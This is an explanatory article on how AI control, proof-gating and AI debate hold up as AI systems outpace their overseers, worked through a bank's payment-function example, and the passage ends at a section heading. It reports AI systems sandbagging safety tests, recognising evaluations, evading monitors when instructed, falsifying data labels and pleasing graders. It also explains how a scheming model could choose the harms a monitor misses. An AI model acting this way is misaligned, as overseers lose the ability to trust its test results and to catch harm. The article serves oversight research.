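# How AI control, proof-gating and AI debate scale as the capability gap widens

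## What are AI control, proof-gating and AI debate, and what is a capability gap?

AI control, proof-gating and AI debate are three schemes for safely using an AI model that nobody trusts. AI control limits the harm the model can do by having a weaker model or a person monitor its actions and by restricting its access to things it could badly damage. In a debate, two strong models argue before a weaker judge, who decides between them. Proof-gating lets an output through only if it comes with a formal proof that a small, simple program has checked. All three schemes rely on something weaker than the model to check it. The capability gap is how far the model exceeds its overseers at the tasks that matter for oversight, and the question is whether each check still works as that gap widens.

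An untrusted model is any capable model that might be working against its overseers, so safety must not depend on its good intentions. Good behaviour in tests cannot rule this out, because the model may share its overseers' goals or may behave well only while misbehaviour would have bad consequences for it. Researchers call the second case scheming. A trusted model is one that its developers judge unlikely to scheme, usually because it is not capable enough to scheme well.

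Using only trusted models would avoid the problem, but it would mean giving up more useful work as stronger models improve. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says those models helped the company's engineers finish software migrations that were otherwise infeasible. A weaker model, by assumption, could not have done that work. People also cannot read everything a strong model produces. According to figures Anthropic published in September 2026, as summarised by the science-visualisation group Globaia, about 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most-used internal platform. One automated monitor there flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer.

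There is still little reason to trust the newest models. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as extremely good at hard problems but also "pretty misaligned", and very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not the user wanted it. This is one commentator's impression, but formal assessments also rely on judgement. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* tentatively agrees with Anthropic's rating of its newest model's misalignment risk as "low", but complains that such ratings come down to "vibes" once the data are in.

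An overseer in this position can plan for the worst case. MAIA's *Week 5*, part of a syllabus from a student AI safety group at MIT, sorts the techniques by how pessimistic they are. It places debate under scalable oversight, the family of methods that help limited overseers judge work too complex for them to evaluate directly. Control is more pessimistic and addresses whether people can prevent catastrophe even if the model is actively scheming against the safety measures. The syllabus also says that assuming a scheming model makes safety claims easier to evaluate. This is because nobody can observe a model's goals, but people can at least investigate what harm it could cause despite the safety measures. They can ask a red team or another model to play the adversary, then measure how much harm gets through. Planning this way doesn't imply that the model is scheming, just as a bank can require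 two signatures on a large transfer without accusing its staff of theft.

An overseer who plans for the worst case spends effort on precautions even if the model turns out to be harmless. Worst-case planning also ties safety to capability, because a weak model's abilities limit the harm it could do, and that limit changes with each new model.

### One function, three checks

Suppose a bank asks an untrusted model to write the function that decides whether a payment request is authorised. The function takes the request (who is asking, which account pays, who receives the money, how much, and with what credentials) and the bank's records, and returns "approve" or "refuse". The bank fears that the few hundred lines of code contain a fault, accidental or deliberate, that makes the function approve a request it should refuse.

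Ordinary testing cannot rule this out. With ten million possible payers, ten million recipients and ten million possible amounts, there are 10²¹ combinations, even without counting credentials. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 30 million years. Any set of tests the bank could practically run will almost certainly miss a fault that affects only a handful of combinations.

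Under AI control, a monitor reads the code and either flags it or lets it pass. The bank either sends flagged code to a person or discards it. Catching the fault depends on the monitor's own ability. The bank can limit the harm from a missed fault by restricting what the function may do, for instance by capping the value of payments it can approve without a second check. Such restrictions are as much a part of control as the monitoring is.

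Under debate, a second strong model attacks the author's code in front of a judge by looking for a request that the function would wrongly approve. If the critic finds one, the judge can run the function on that request, see that it approves, and check the result against the bank's rules without understanding the code. Debate is appealing because a weak judge can confirm a fault that took a strong model to find. Some disputes are harder to settle. The critic may claim that a fault arises only from a long interaction between several parts of the bank's system, and the author may reply that the interaction cannot occur. The judge then has to follow an argument instead of running a test. The bank does not have to trust the critic any more than the author. Debate rewards each model for winning, in the hope that winning is easier for the side that is right.

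Under proof-gating, the bank first writes a specification, which is a formal statement of what the code must satisfy. Here, the specification is that for every request x, if the function approves x, then x is authorised. The untrusted model supplies the function and a formal proof that it meets the specification, and a proof checker tests whether each step of the proof follows from fixed rules. The bank uses the function if every step passes and rejects it if any step fails. This doesn't require understanding why the code works, and the guarantee covers all 10²¹ combinations at once. However, the guarantee relies on the specification's definition of "authorised", and a function that refuses every request would also satisfy this specification, so the bank has to write the specification carefully.

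### Soundness and completeness

Two properties from the theory of proofs make the schemes comparable. Take the claim "this function approves no unauthorised request". A scheme is sound if it rejects the claim whenever the claim is false, whoever makes it and however they argue. It is complete if, whenever the claim is true, an honest model has some way to get it accepted. Schemes that rely on fallible judges or monitors satisfy these only up to some probability of error, so one can write:

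- Soundness: for every false claim and every strategy of the untrusted model, the scheme accepts with probability at most ε.
- Completeness: for every true claim there is some honest strategy with which the scheme accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

Soundness matters for safety, because when it fails the bank installs a faulty function and pays out money it should have kept. Completeness matters for usefulness. When it fails, the bank throws away good code and has to find another way to get the work done. Either property is trivial to get alone. The bank could get perfect soundness by rejecting everything the model writes, or completeness by accepting everything, but the first would leave it with no software and the second with no protection.

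A made-up example illustrates the two errors. Suppose the bank receives 1,000 functions, of which 10 are faulty, and its monitor catches 90% of faulty functions while wrongly flagging 5% of good ones. On average, one faulty function gets through and about 50 good ones are held up. However, the 90% is an average over the faults the bank used to test its monitor, while soundness is defined over every strategy. A scheming model has no reason to produce the same mix of faults. If it can work out which kinds the monitor tends to miss, it can submit those, and the monitor's catch rate on them could be close to zero.

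The words "every" and "some" in the definitions also explain why a growing capability gap mainly threatens soundness. A more capable model has more strategies available, so a promise about every strategy becomes harder to keep, unless the promise doesn't depend on the model's abilities. Completeness needs only one honest strategy that works, and a stronger model should find one more often. This helps proof-gating, which used to face the obvious objection that nobody could produce the proofs. Anthropic says that in prerelease testing its model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, meaning that it rewrote the proof in a language that a proof checker can read. This is a company's account of its own product, and number theory is very different from banking software, but the result weakens the objection. Control may not get the same benefit, because an honest model that writes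 cleverer code than its monitor can follow will see more of that code flagged, unless it takes care to write simply.

### Two gaps, and why one score can hide them

A debate has two capability gaps, though people speak of "the capability gap" as if there were one. The first is between the overseer and the AI being overseen. In debate, that means the judge and the debaters, and in AI control, it means the monitor and the model it watches. The second is between the two debaters.

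The two gaps can change independently. If the bank has two copies of the same frontier model debate, with a bank clerk as judge, the debaters are evenly matched and the clerk is much less capable than either. If it uses last year's model as the critic and keeps the clerk, the gap between the clerk and the author is the same as before, but the critic may also miss the fault, in which case the clerk will hear no good argument against the code. Improving both debaters equally widens the first gap and leaves the second unchanged. A result showing that debate works with a weak judge is therefore little evidence of whether it works with a weak critic. Control involves only the first gap, which researchers sometimes express in Elo ratings, borrowed from chess.

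Either gap is hard to express as a single number because capability is uneven. Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*. R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index* contrasts a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with a test of reading analogue clocks, on which the best model was right 50.1% of the time and people 90.1%. The same article reports a test that asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. On a single run, 42 of them said to walk, which would leave the car at home.

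The same unevenness appears between models with nearly equal overall scores. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch set the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the units are arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists that model at 152 and OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro at 151. However, Claude Opus 4.5 scores 14% on chess puzzles and GPT-5 Pro scores 48%, and on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark they score 5% and 20%. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167.

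For the payment function, the software figure is closer to what the bank needs, but it does not measure skill at spotting deliberately hidden faults. A monitor could match the untrusted model on every published score and still be poor at this. Uneven abilities also make it harder to judge which models can be trusted. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models can receive low scores despite being very capable in their own field, so a low overall score is weak evidence that a model lacks the specific skills needed for scheming.

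### How far behind is a trusted model one year old?

Despite those cautions, the index gives a sense of how fast models are improving. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. On that trend, a trusted model that was the best in the world a year ago is now 14 points behind the current best.

AI capabilities have grown faster than the trend over the past year. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked second of the 148 models that Epoch AI tracked when Anthropic released it in November 2025. About a year later, Epoch ranks it 61st of 240, and its score of 152 is 21 points below the best score of 173. Much of that gap opened in one jump, from Astra's leading score of 166 in September 2026 to the 174 that Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, showed for Claude Fable 5.2 by mid-November. Differences of a point or two between pages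 mean little, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results come in. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) also describes a change of statistical method that may account for some of these differences.

Those figures leave out unreleased models, but a company has to oversee its strongest internal model before anyone else uses it. METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic's models from the inside between August and October 2026. Globaia reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models, including internal ones, had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, up from about 15 before, on Anthropic's own version of the index. Including other companies' models reduces the speed-up from 1.9 times to 1.4. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still have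 argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single step up.

Points on an arbitrary scale are hard to picture, but there is a rough conversion. When the index launched, Epoch AI observed that 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time. Applied to the three estimates, it gives:

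| Basis for the estimate | Points behind after a year | Doublings | Ratio of task lengths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trend since September 2024 (Epoch AI) | 14 | 2.8 | about 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 against the best model a year later (Epoch AI) | 21 | 4.2 | about 18 |
| Anthropic's models since October 2025 (METR, via Globaia) | 29 | 5.8 | about 56 |

The first row is the most reliable. In METR's own series, the time horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, which also comes to 2.8 doublings a year. The other two rows apply an old rule of thumb to time horizons above about 16 hours, where METR calls its measurements unreliable. The last row also applies the rule to a different version of the index.

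A more basic objection, from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks that a program can mark. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that horizons on real research work are much shorter and grow more slowly. He is probably right that the ratios overstate the gap for messy work. Writing or checking a payment function is closer to a well-defined task, so the benchmark figures are less misleading there than for work like running a research programme.

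All of this assumes that the bank replaces its trusted model every year with one that was recently at the frontier, which may not be possible. If developers trust a model because it is too weak to scheme well, newer models will no longer qualify once they pass some level of capability. The bank would then have to keep its old trusted model while frontier models improved. A bank that had stopped upgrading at GPT-5 in August 2025 would have been 16 points behind the frontier in September 2026 and about 24 points behind by mid-November.

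## How much weaker than the untrusted model can a monitor be?

A monitor has to be weak enough for its developers to trust and capable enough to understand what it inspects, and these demands conflict. The bank could use a second copy of the untrusted model to review the payment function, which the copy would fully understand. But if the model is scheming, the copy probably is too, and could approve the faulty code on purpose. A small, old model is unlikely to do that, but it may not notice the fault. The bank could also use its own programmers, whom it has other reasons to trust, but they read slowly and don't get better with each new generation of models.

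Together, the two demands limit usable monitors to a range of capability. Suppose for simplicity that a single score measures capability. Let U be the untrusted model's score, T the highest score at which developers would still trust a model, and g the most points by which a monitor can trail the untrusted model and still understand enough to catch harm. A usable monitor then scores between U − g and T, a range of T + g − U points.

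If T were 150 and g were 20, both invented numbers, a trusted model would have to score between 140 and 150 to monitor an untrusted model that scores 160. If the untrusted model scored 170, only a trusted model at exactly 150 would qualify, and above 170 none would. Starting from 160, the range would close in about eight and a half months at Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year, or in about four months at the 29 points a year that METR found for Anthropic's models. These aren't forecasts, because nobody has measured T or g. But if trust depends on weakness, each point the untrusted model gains narrows the range by a point.

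Developers can raise T by finding grounds for trust other than weakness, for instance by having models they have already checked oversee slightly stronger ones. They can raise g by making the work easier to inspect, for instance by asking for simple code or letting the monitor read the model's reasoning. The value of g also depends on the type of harm. A weak monitor can recognize that deleting the bank's records is bad, but it may not detect that a piece of research is deliberately poor.

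Old models are not always trustworthy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company used an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor in its main tests of how easily a monitor can detect Astra's misbehaviour. It also describes a simulated research task that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave to both models. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. The task had nothing to do with monitoring, so it doesn't show that Sol would lie about what it sees. But it suggests that developers need to judge whether each model is too weak to scheme well, and can't infer this from its age.

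### The arithmetic of missed actions

Let d be the probability that the monitor catches a given harmful action, and suppose one catch ends the run. Harm that needs a single missed action happens with probability 1 − d. If the harm needs m missed actions in a row and misses are independent, the probability is (1 − d)^m.

| Catch rate d | Harm needs 1 missed action | Harm needs 3 | Harm needs 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
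| 10% | 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | about 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% | one in ten billion |

How weak a monitor can be therefore depends heavily on how many harmful actions it can miss before the harm is done. A monitor that catches only half of all harmful actions is nearly useless against a single decisive act but very good against a plan with ten steps. To keep the chance of harm below 1%, the bank needs a catch rate of 99% against the single act but only 37% against the ten-step plan.

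This is the reason for separating high-stakes from low-stakes harm. In a high-stakes setting, one missed action can do serious, irreversible damage, such as sending the bank's entire reserves abroad. In a low-stakes setting, each action does little damage and the harm has to build up. If the model keeps trying until the monitor catches it, a monitor with catch rate d misses (1 − d)/d actions on average. Even a monitor with a catch rate of 1% misses only 99 on average, so if each costs the bank £100, the expected loss is £9,900. Restrictions can turn a high-stakes setting into a low-stakes one. For example, if the payments that the function can approve alone are capped, stealing a large sum takes many approvals instead of one, which gives a weak monitor many chances to catch the theft.

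The formula also assumes that a catch comes in time to prevent the harm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the company's targets for training and testing its strongest models with tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That could leave an hour between the action and the pause, in which a model that acts every ten seconds would take 360 actions. For fast harms, d has to mean the chance of stopping the action before it does the damage, which may be much lower than the chance of noticing it.

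A bigger problem is that the formula assumes misses are independent. Suppose the monitor always catches half the kinds of harmful action and never catches the other half. A test with an even mix gives d = 0.5, so the formula gives a chance of about 0.1% for ten misses in a row. But a model that picks one kind at random and sticks to it will succeed half the time, and a model that knows which kinds the monitor misses will succeed every time.

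If there is even a 5% chance that the model has found a kind of action the monitor cannot recognise, the chance of harm never falls below 5%, however many steps the harm needs. More capable models are likely to be better at predicting what a monitor will miss, so the assumption that the monitor's misses are independent becomes less accurate as the gap widens. Running the same monitor ten times doesn't fix this, because a monitor that cannot follow the code on the first reading probably cannot follow it on the tenth.

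### The cost of false alarms

The bank could try to raise d by telling the monitor to flag anything remotely suspicious, but people then have to review the flags. If the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of a million harmless actions, reviewing those 1,000 flags at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours, or a week's work for about six people. If there are also 10 harmful actions and the monitor catches 9, the reviewers will see about 111 false alarms for every harmful action. They also have to recognise the harmful ones, which is hard if the untrusted model is better than they are at the task.

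In OpenAI's figures, the number of cases people would have to review depends heavily on the severity cut-off. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the last step of each in a simulation, and had its monitor grade the results for severity from 0 to 4. It reports 34 flags at severity 3 or above, where 3 means behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor graded another 13.62% of tasks at severity 1 or 2. At these rates, people would have about 630 cases to review per million tasks with a cut-off of 3, and about 137,000 with a cut-off of 1. Many of the flags were presumably correct, so these are not false-alarm rates. Severity 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI says the monitor has only ever assigned it in false alarms or artificial tests.

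The number of reviewers grows much more slowly than the number of AI actions. If usage rises tenfold and the bank still has time for only 1,000 reviews, the false-alarm rate has to fall from 0.1% to 0.01%. With the same monitor, this requires a stricter cut-off, which lowers d. A wider capability gap makes the trade-off worse, because a monitor that can interpret less of the work is worse at distinguishing clever honest actions from harmful ones.

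Automated filters can do much of the reviewing. At Anthropic, only about one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a human reviewer. But then safety depends mostly on the automated stages between flagging and human review. Computing power seems to be less of an obstacle than people's time, since Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the models it covers.

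### Evidence that expires

The case for control is based on test results, such as the share of a red team's attempts that get through. Developers can use these results in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) briefly outlines how Google DeepMind might combine technical safeguards into safety cases for artificial general intelligence.

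A test result of this kind has limits even when everyone is honest. If a red team makes 300 attempts and the monitor catches them all, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure applies only to attempts like the red team's. A stronger model may think of others, so the result holds only up to the capability level the red team tested. The bank has to repeat the work for each new model, and the old result gives little reason to expect the new result to be as good.

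Things are worse if the untrusted model plays the adversary in testing and holds back. Suppose it could get past the monitor 40% of the time but deliberately succeeds in only 5% of its attempts. For harm that needs three missed actions, the bank would calculate a risk of 0.0125% (0.05³) when the true risk is 6.4% (0.4³), about 500 times higher. Using people or other models as the red team avoids this problem, but they may not be capable enough to find the attacks that the untrusted model could find.

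This deliberate underperformance is called sandbagging, and developers can no longer assume that they would notice it. After testing Astra under instructions to underperform, OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to do so covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". The tests don't show that Astra would choose to underperform, but a worst-case plan has to allow for the possibility.

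Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, against 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo, which had only three days for testing, concluded that because of this awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Such awareness makes tests of what a model is inclined to do less reliable, more so than tests of what it is able to do. Control relies mainly on tests of ability, where awareness matters only if it leads the model to hold back.

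Tests can also miss failures that involve no deception. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some staff a model trained for long-running tasks. They saw failures that the pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring of whole runs. Models that work for longer have more opportunities to do something unwanted, including things nobody thought to test for.

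### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

So far, monitors have had a big advantage because models write out much of their reasoning in a chain of thought before they act. A monitor that can read a plan doesn't have to work it out from the actions, so it can be considerably weaker than the model. In the notation above, legible reasoning raises g.

That advantage is shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that monitors can detect misbehaviour from Astra's reasoning and actions less reliably than from GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning, and it has more control over what that reasoning reveals. It sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors when the company instructed it to.

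Astra also needs to write out less of its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated the length of maths problem that each model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The system card reports 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its figure. But even a much smaller increase would give monitors less to read for the same amount of thinking.

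OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning that it needs to write out, so the risk may be largely limited to misbehaviour simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. OpenAI also expects a monitor that sees only actions to flag many kinds of highly destructive behaviour. Action-only monitors did better with Astra than with Sol, although monitors that saw everything generally did worse. Action-only monitors are weak against subtle harm, where a malicious action looks like an honest mistake. If a model does poor work on a safety research project, its actions alone may not show whether it was trying.

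There is some disagreement about where the trend comes from. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation before the model writes anything, alarmed several safety experts. They were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until people cannot read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

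OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. It found that this control rose together with the ability to act without written reasoning, and it is still investigating the cause. If greater capability is the cause, a rule against one architecture would not be enough, and the capability gap that a monitor can tolerate would tend to shrink as models improve. The range of usable monitors would then narrow even faster than in the example with a fixed g, because the minimum capability a monitor needs would rise faster.

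OpenAI responds by relying less on monitoring. The OpenAI overview calls alignment the "primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour and treats monitoring as an additional layer. This may be sensible, but it isn't AI control in the strict sense, because control is supposed to keep people safe even if alignment has failed. OpenAI justifies releasing Astra despite its lower monitorability by arguing that Astra respects security and safety restrictions more often than Sol. Part of the evidence comes from the kind of tests Apollo considered weak. In the system card, OpenAI also promises to limit further loss of monitorability unless it finds other ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations, but it doesn't specify the limit.

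Later in September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI's guidelines call for live monitoring that catches a high share of misaligned actions, and for blocking thresholds linked to how often models recognise tests. They also call for developers to hide the chain of thought from automated graders, because training could otherwise reward a model for reasoning that merely looks harmless. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review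 each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. These precautions are sensible, but they cover only this stage of training, not the use of the finished model.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (which restrict what a model can reach) during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls matter more once the model has broader access. By November, the version of Astra measured in September was out of date, as thezvi's *AI #197* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model. OpenAI still sees the same trend, stating in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November) that models have become "increasingly difficult to monitor as they have grown more capable".

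### Does control only have to work for a while?

Supporters of control can accept most of this. They need a weak monitor to work only for a limited period, not against arbitrarily capable models. During that period, the untrusted model does useful research, which people use to build something better, such as monitors that don't depend on the chain of thought or models that can be trusted for reasons other than being weak. On this view, control succeeds if the replacement is ready before the range closes.

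This is a good reply, but the useful work is largely safety research, where monitors have trouble telling sabotage from honest failure. A model could slow the search for a replacement just by being less helpful than it could be. Some evidence is encouraging. The AI Security Institute found no instances of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted, and very few refusals to help. But the institute tested a narrow set of behaviours in simulations, and good behaviour from Astra is weaker evidence about its successors.

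The other difficulty is that monitoring may not improve as fast as models do. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects current methods of auditing alignment to degrade further. He thinks AI will probably help with alignment and monitoring, but not fast enough to keep up if pretraining, the stage where a model learns to predict large amounts of text, accelerates as much as it could. He believes a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. If he is right, there will be less time to improve auditing and monitoring.

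He proposes slowing the development of untrusted models. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He wants them to agree not to cross set limits until monitoring reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the idea and later said that monitorability and alignment would be the immediate limits on progress.

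In the earlier example, such an agreement would keep U fixed while researchers work on raising T and g. That would allow enough time for control research, provided the companies stop before the range has closed. Perplexity measures general ability at prediction, not what a particular monitor can catch, so the companies can't use it to determine when the range will close. They would have to rely on the milestone instead, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it.

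## How large a gap does debate tolerate in theory?

A monitor has to understand the work it inspects, but a debate judge may not have to, because the debaters can narrow their dispute to a point small enough for the judge to check.

Suppose the bank runs a program that adds up what it owes its customers at the end of the day. The program takes 2²⁰ steps, or about a million. The author and the critic are both untrusted models. The author reports a total of £4.1 million, and the critic says the right total is £3.9 million. The judge is a clerk who can check one step, such as adding a single payment to a running total, but doesn't have time to check them all.

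In the first round, both debaters state what the program's memory contained after step 524,288, the halfway point. If they disagree, they keep the first half of the run. If they agree, the dispute must be about the second half, so they keep that. Either way, 524,288 steps remain, and the debaters agree about the memory at the start of that stretch but disagree about it at the end. They repeat this on the remaining steps, halving them each round, until only one step is left after 20 rounds. The clerk computes that step and sees which debater is wrong.

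### From a million steps to PSPACE

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) shows how far debate can in principle extend what a weak judge can decide. Doubling the length of the program being debated adds only one round, so the judge's work grows very slowly.

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which the best play by both debaters leads to the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A polynomial-time judge takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question, such as its square. A computer with n bits of memory can pass through at most 2ⁿ different states before it repeats one and loops forever. A problem in PSPACE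 can therefore take exponentially many steps, but repeatedly halving them until one is left takes only polynomially many rounds.

The theorem also has a more general explanation. Let H(q, x) be the judge's verdict on a question q after seeing an argument x. If only one model speaks, it can win when some x makes the judge accept, which covers the problems whose answers are easy to check once someone has found them (the class NP). If a critic may reply with y, the author wins only if some x survives every possible y:

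∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1

Each further reply adds another quantifier ("for some" or "for every") and lets the same judge decide harder questions. With polynomially many replies, the judge can decide any problem in PSPACE.

On this measure, the gap between the judge and the debaters can be exponential. But the result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power because, as in the bank's example, the critic has to know the halfway results. Suppose the author's false total comes from one wrong step. If the critic misjudges which half contains that step, the debate moves to the half without the mistake, and the clerk ends up checking a correct step. A critic that picks the right half 99% of the time, independently in each round, would catch the lie in 82% of debates (0.99²⁰). At 90% it would catch 12%, and by guessing it would catch about one in a million.

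A modern model can easily run a program of a million steps. For a program of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, the judge would need only 100 rounds, but a critic running a billion steps a second would take about 40 trillion years to find the result. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that their complexity results were analogies and didn't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. They based the case for debate on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

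### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with human debaters cast doubt on that claim. In the second half of 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI studied how non-experts could get correct answers from experts, work described in *Writeup*. *Debate update*, the follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, reports tests with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems, including evasive and ambiguous answers, but couldn't fix one. A dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

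In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but the argument is long, only a few of its steps are wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows how to find them in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater claims that it has no factors, arguing that there are none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but reliably identifying which one in every round would amount to factoring the number. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one splits the chosen range again, and the debate almost always ends at a small range that contains no factor.

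Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for factors. Their physics questions, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, were more worrying. As far as they could tell, someone could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they studied, and these arguments looked much like honest ones. Honest arguments were also long, and one error could invalidate them. Two that they laid out each had around 30 parts when the debaters had expanded less than half the argument.

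A long argument with a hidden flaw therefore looks nearly the same to the judge as a correct one. In both cases, the opponent says there must be a mistake somewhere, and every step that anyone checks turns out to be fine. A judge who accepts such arguments loses soundness, and one who rejects them loses completeness, because many true conclusions also need long arguments.

The gap between debaters matters because an obfuscated argument can take little work to produce and a great deal to refute, so even an equally capable critic may lose. The critic would have to be far more capable than the author, but the author is already the best model available to the bank. Last year's model would do even worse as the critic.

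Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited power, people can essentially trust only conclusions that those debaters have the resources to verify. If the debaters run in polynomial time, what a judge can trust shrinks from PSPACE to a complexity class called MA. Roughly, MA contains the problems whose answers have a proof of manageable length that a quick, possibly randomised, program could check. That is still useful, but it covers much less than the original result did.

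### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers one repair that works within this limit. In its debates, the honest side needs only polynomial resources, even if the liar's are unlimited. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of the argument, the other names one step that it says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If the argument has T steps, the honest debater needs about T log T time, and the number of human judgements does not depend on T.

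A liar gains nothing from unlimited capability, because the rules determine each line from the lines before it. If the final answer is wrong, at least one line doesn't follow, and the critic can find it by checking the lines in order. This takes about as long as doing the work honestly, no matter how capable the liar is.

The setting includes steps that depend on human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and nobody has time to check every passage of every draft. A person would have to judge only a fixed number of sentences if the critic reads the whole contract and can predict how people would judge each passage. They acknowledge that this assumption may credit models with too much ability.

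People also disagree, so the researchers extended the result to judgements that vary from person to person. Suppose the author is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out as flawed. It has to estimate what share of people would agree, say 75%. If the critic objects, human raters look at the study, and the author wins if the share who agree is close enough to its estimate. This works only if small errors don't add up to a different conclusion. If an error in the estimated shares can change the probability of the final answer by at most K times the size of the error, the number of human judgements needed grows with K².

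The number of human judgements needed is constant but large. With the constants in the published protocol and K = 1, settling one dispute takes about 20 million samples of human judgement. Theorists rarely try to keep such constants low, so a practical version would presumably need far fewer, but the bank can't work out how many from the theorem.

The bigger limitation is that the author has to write out the whole argument, in steps that people could check given enough time. For the payment function, that means documenting why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable criticism in advance. The author could write an argument of 10,000 steps, but not one that checks all 10²¹ possible requests one by one, and there may be no shorter argument that people can follow. A very capable model may have good grounds for concluding that its code is right but be unable to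 turn them into such steps. Doubly-efficient debate therefore tolerates any gap in the liar's favour, but only on questions where the true answer has an argument of manageable length that people could check.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

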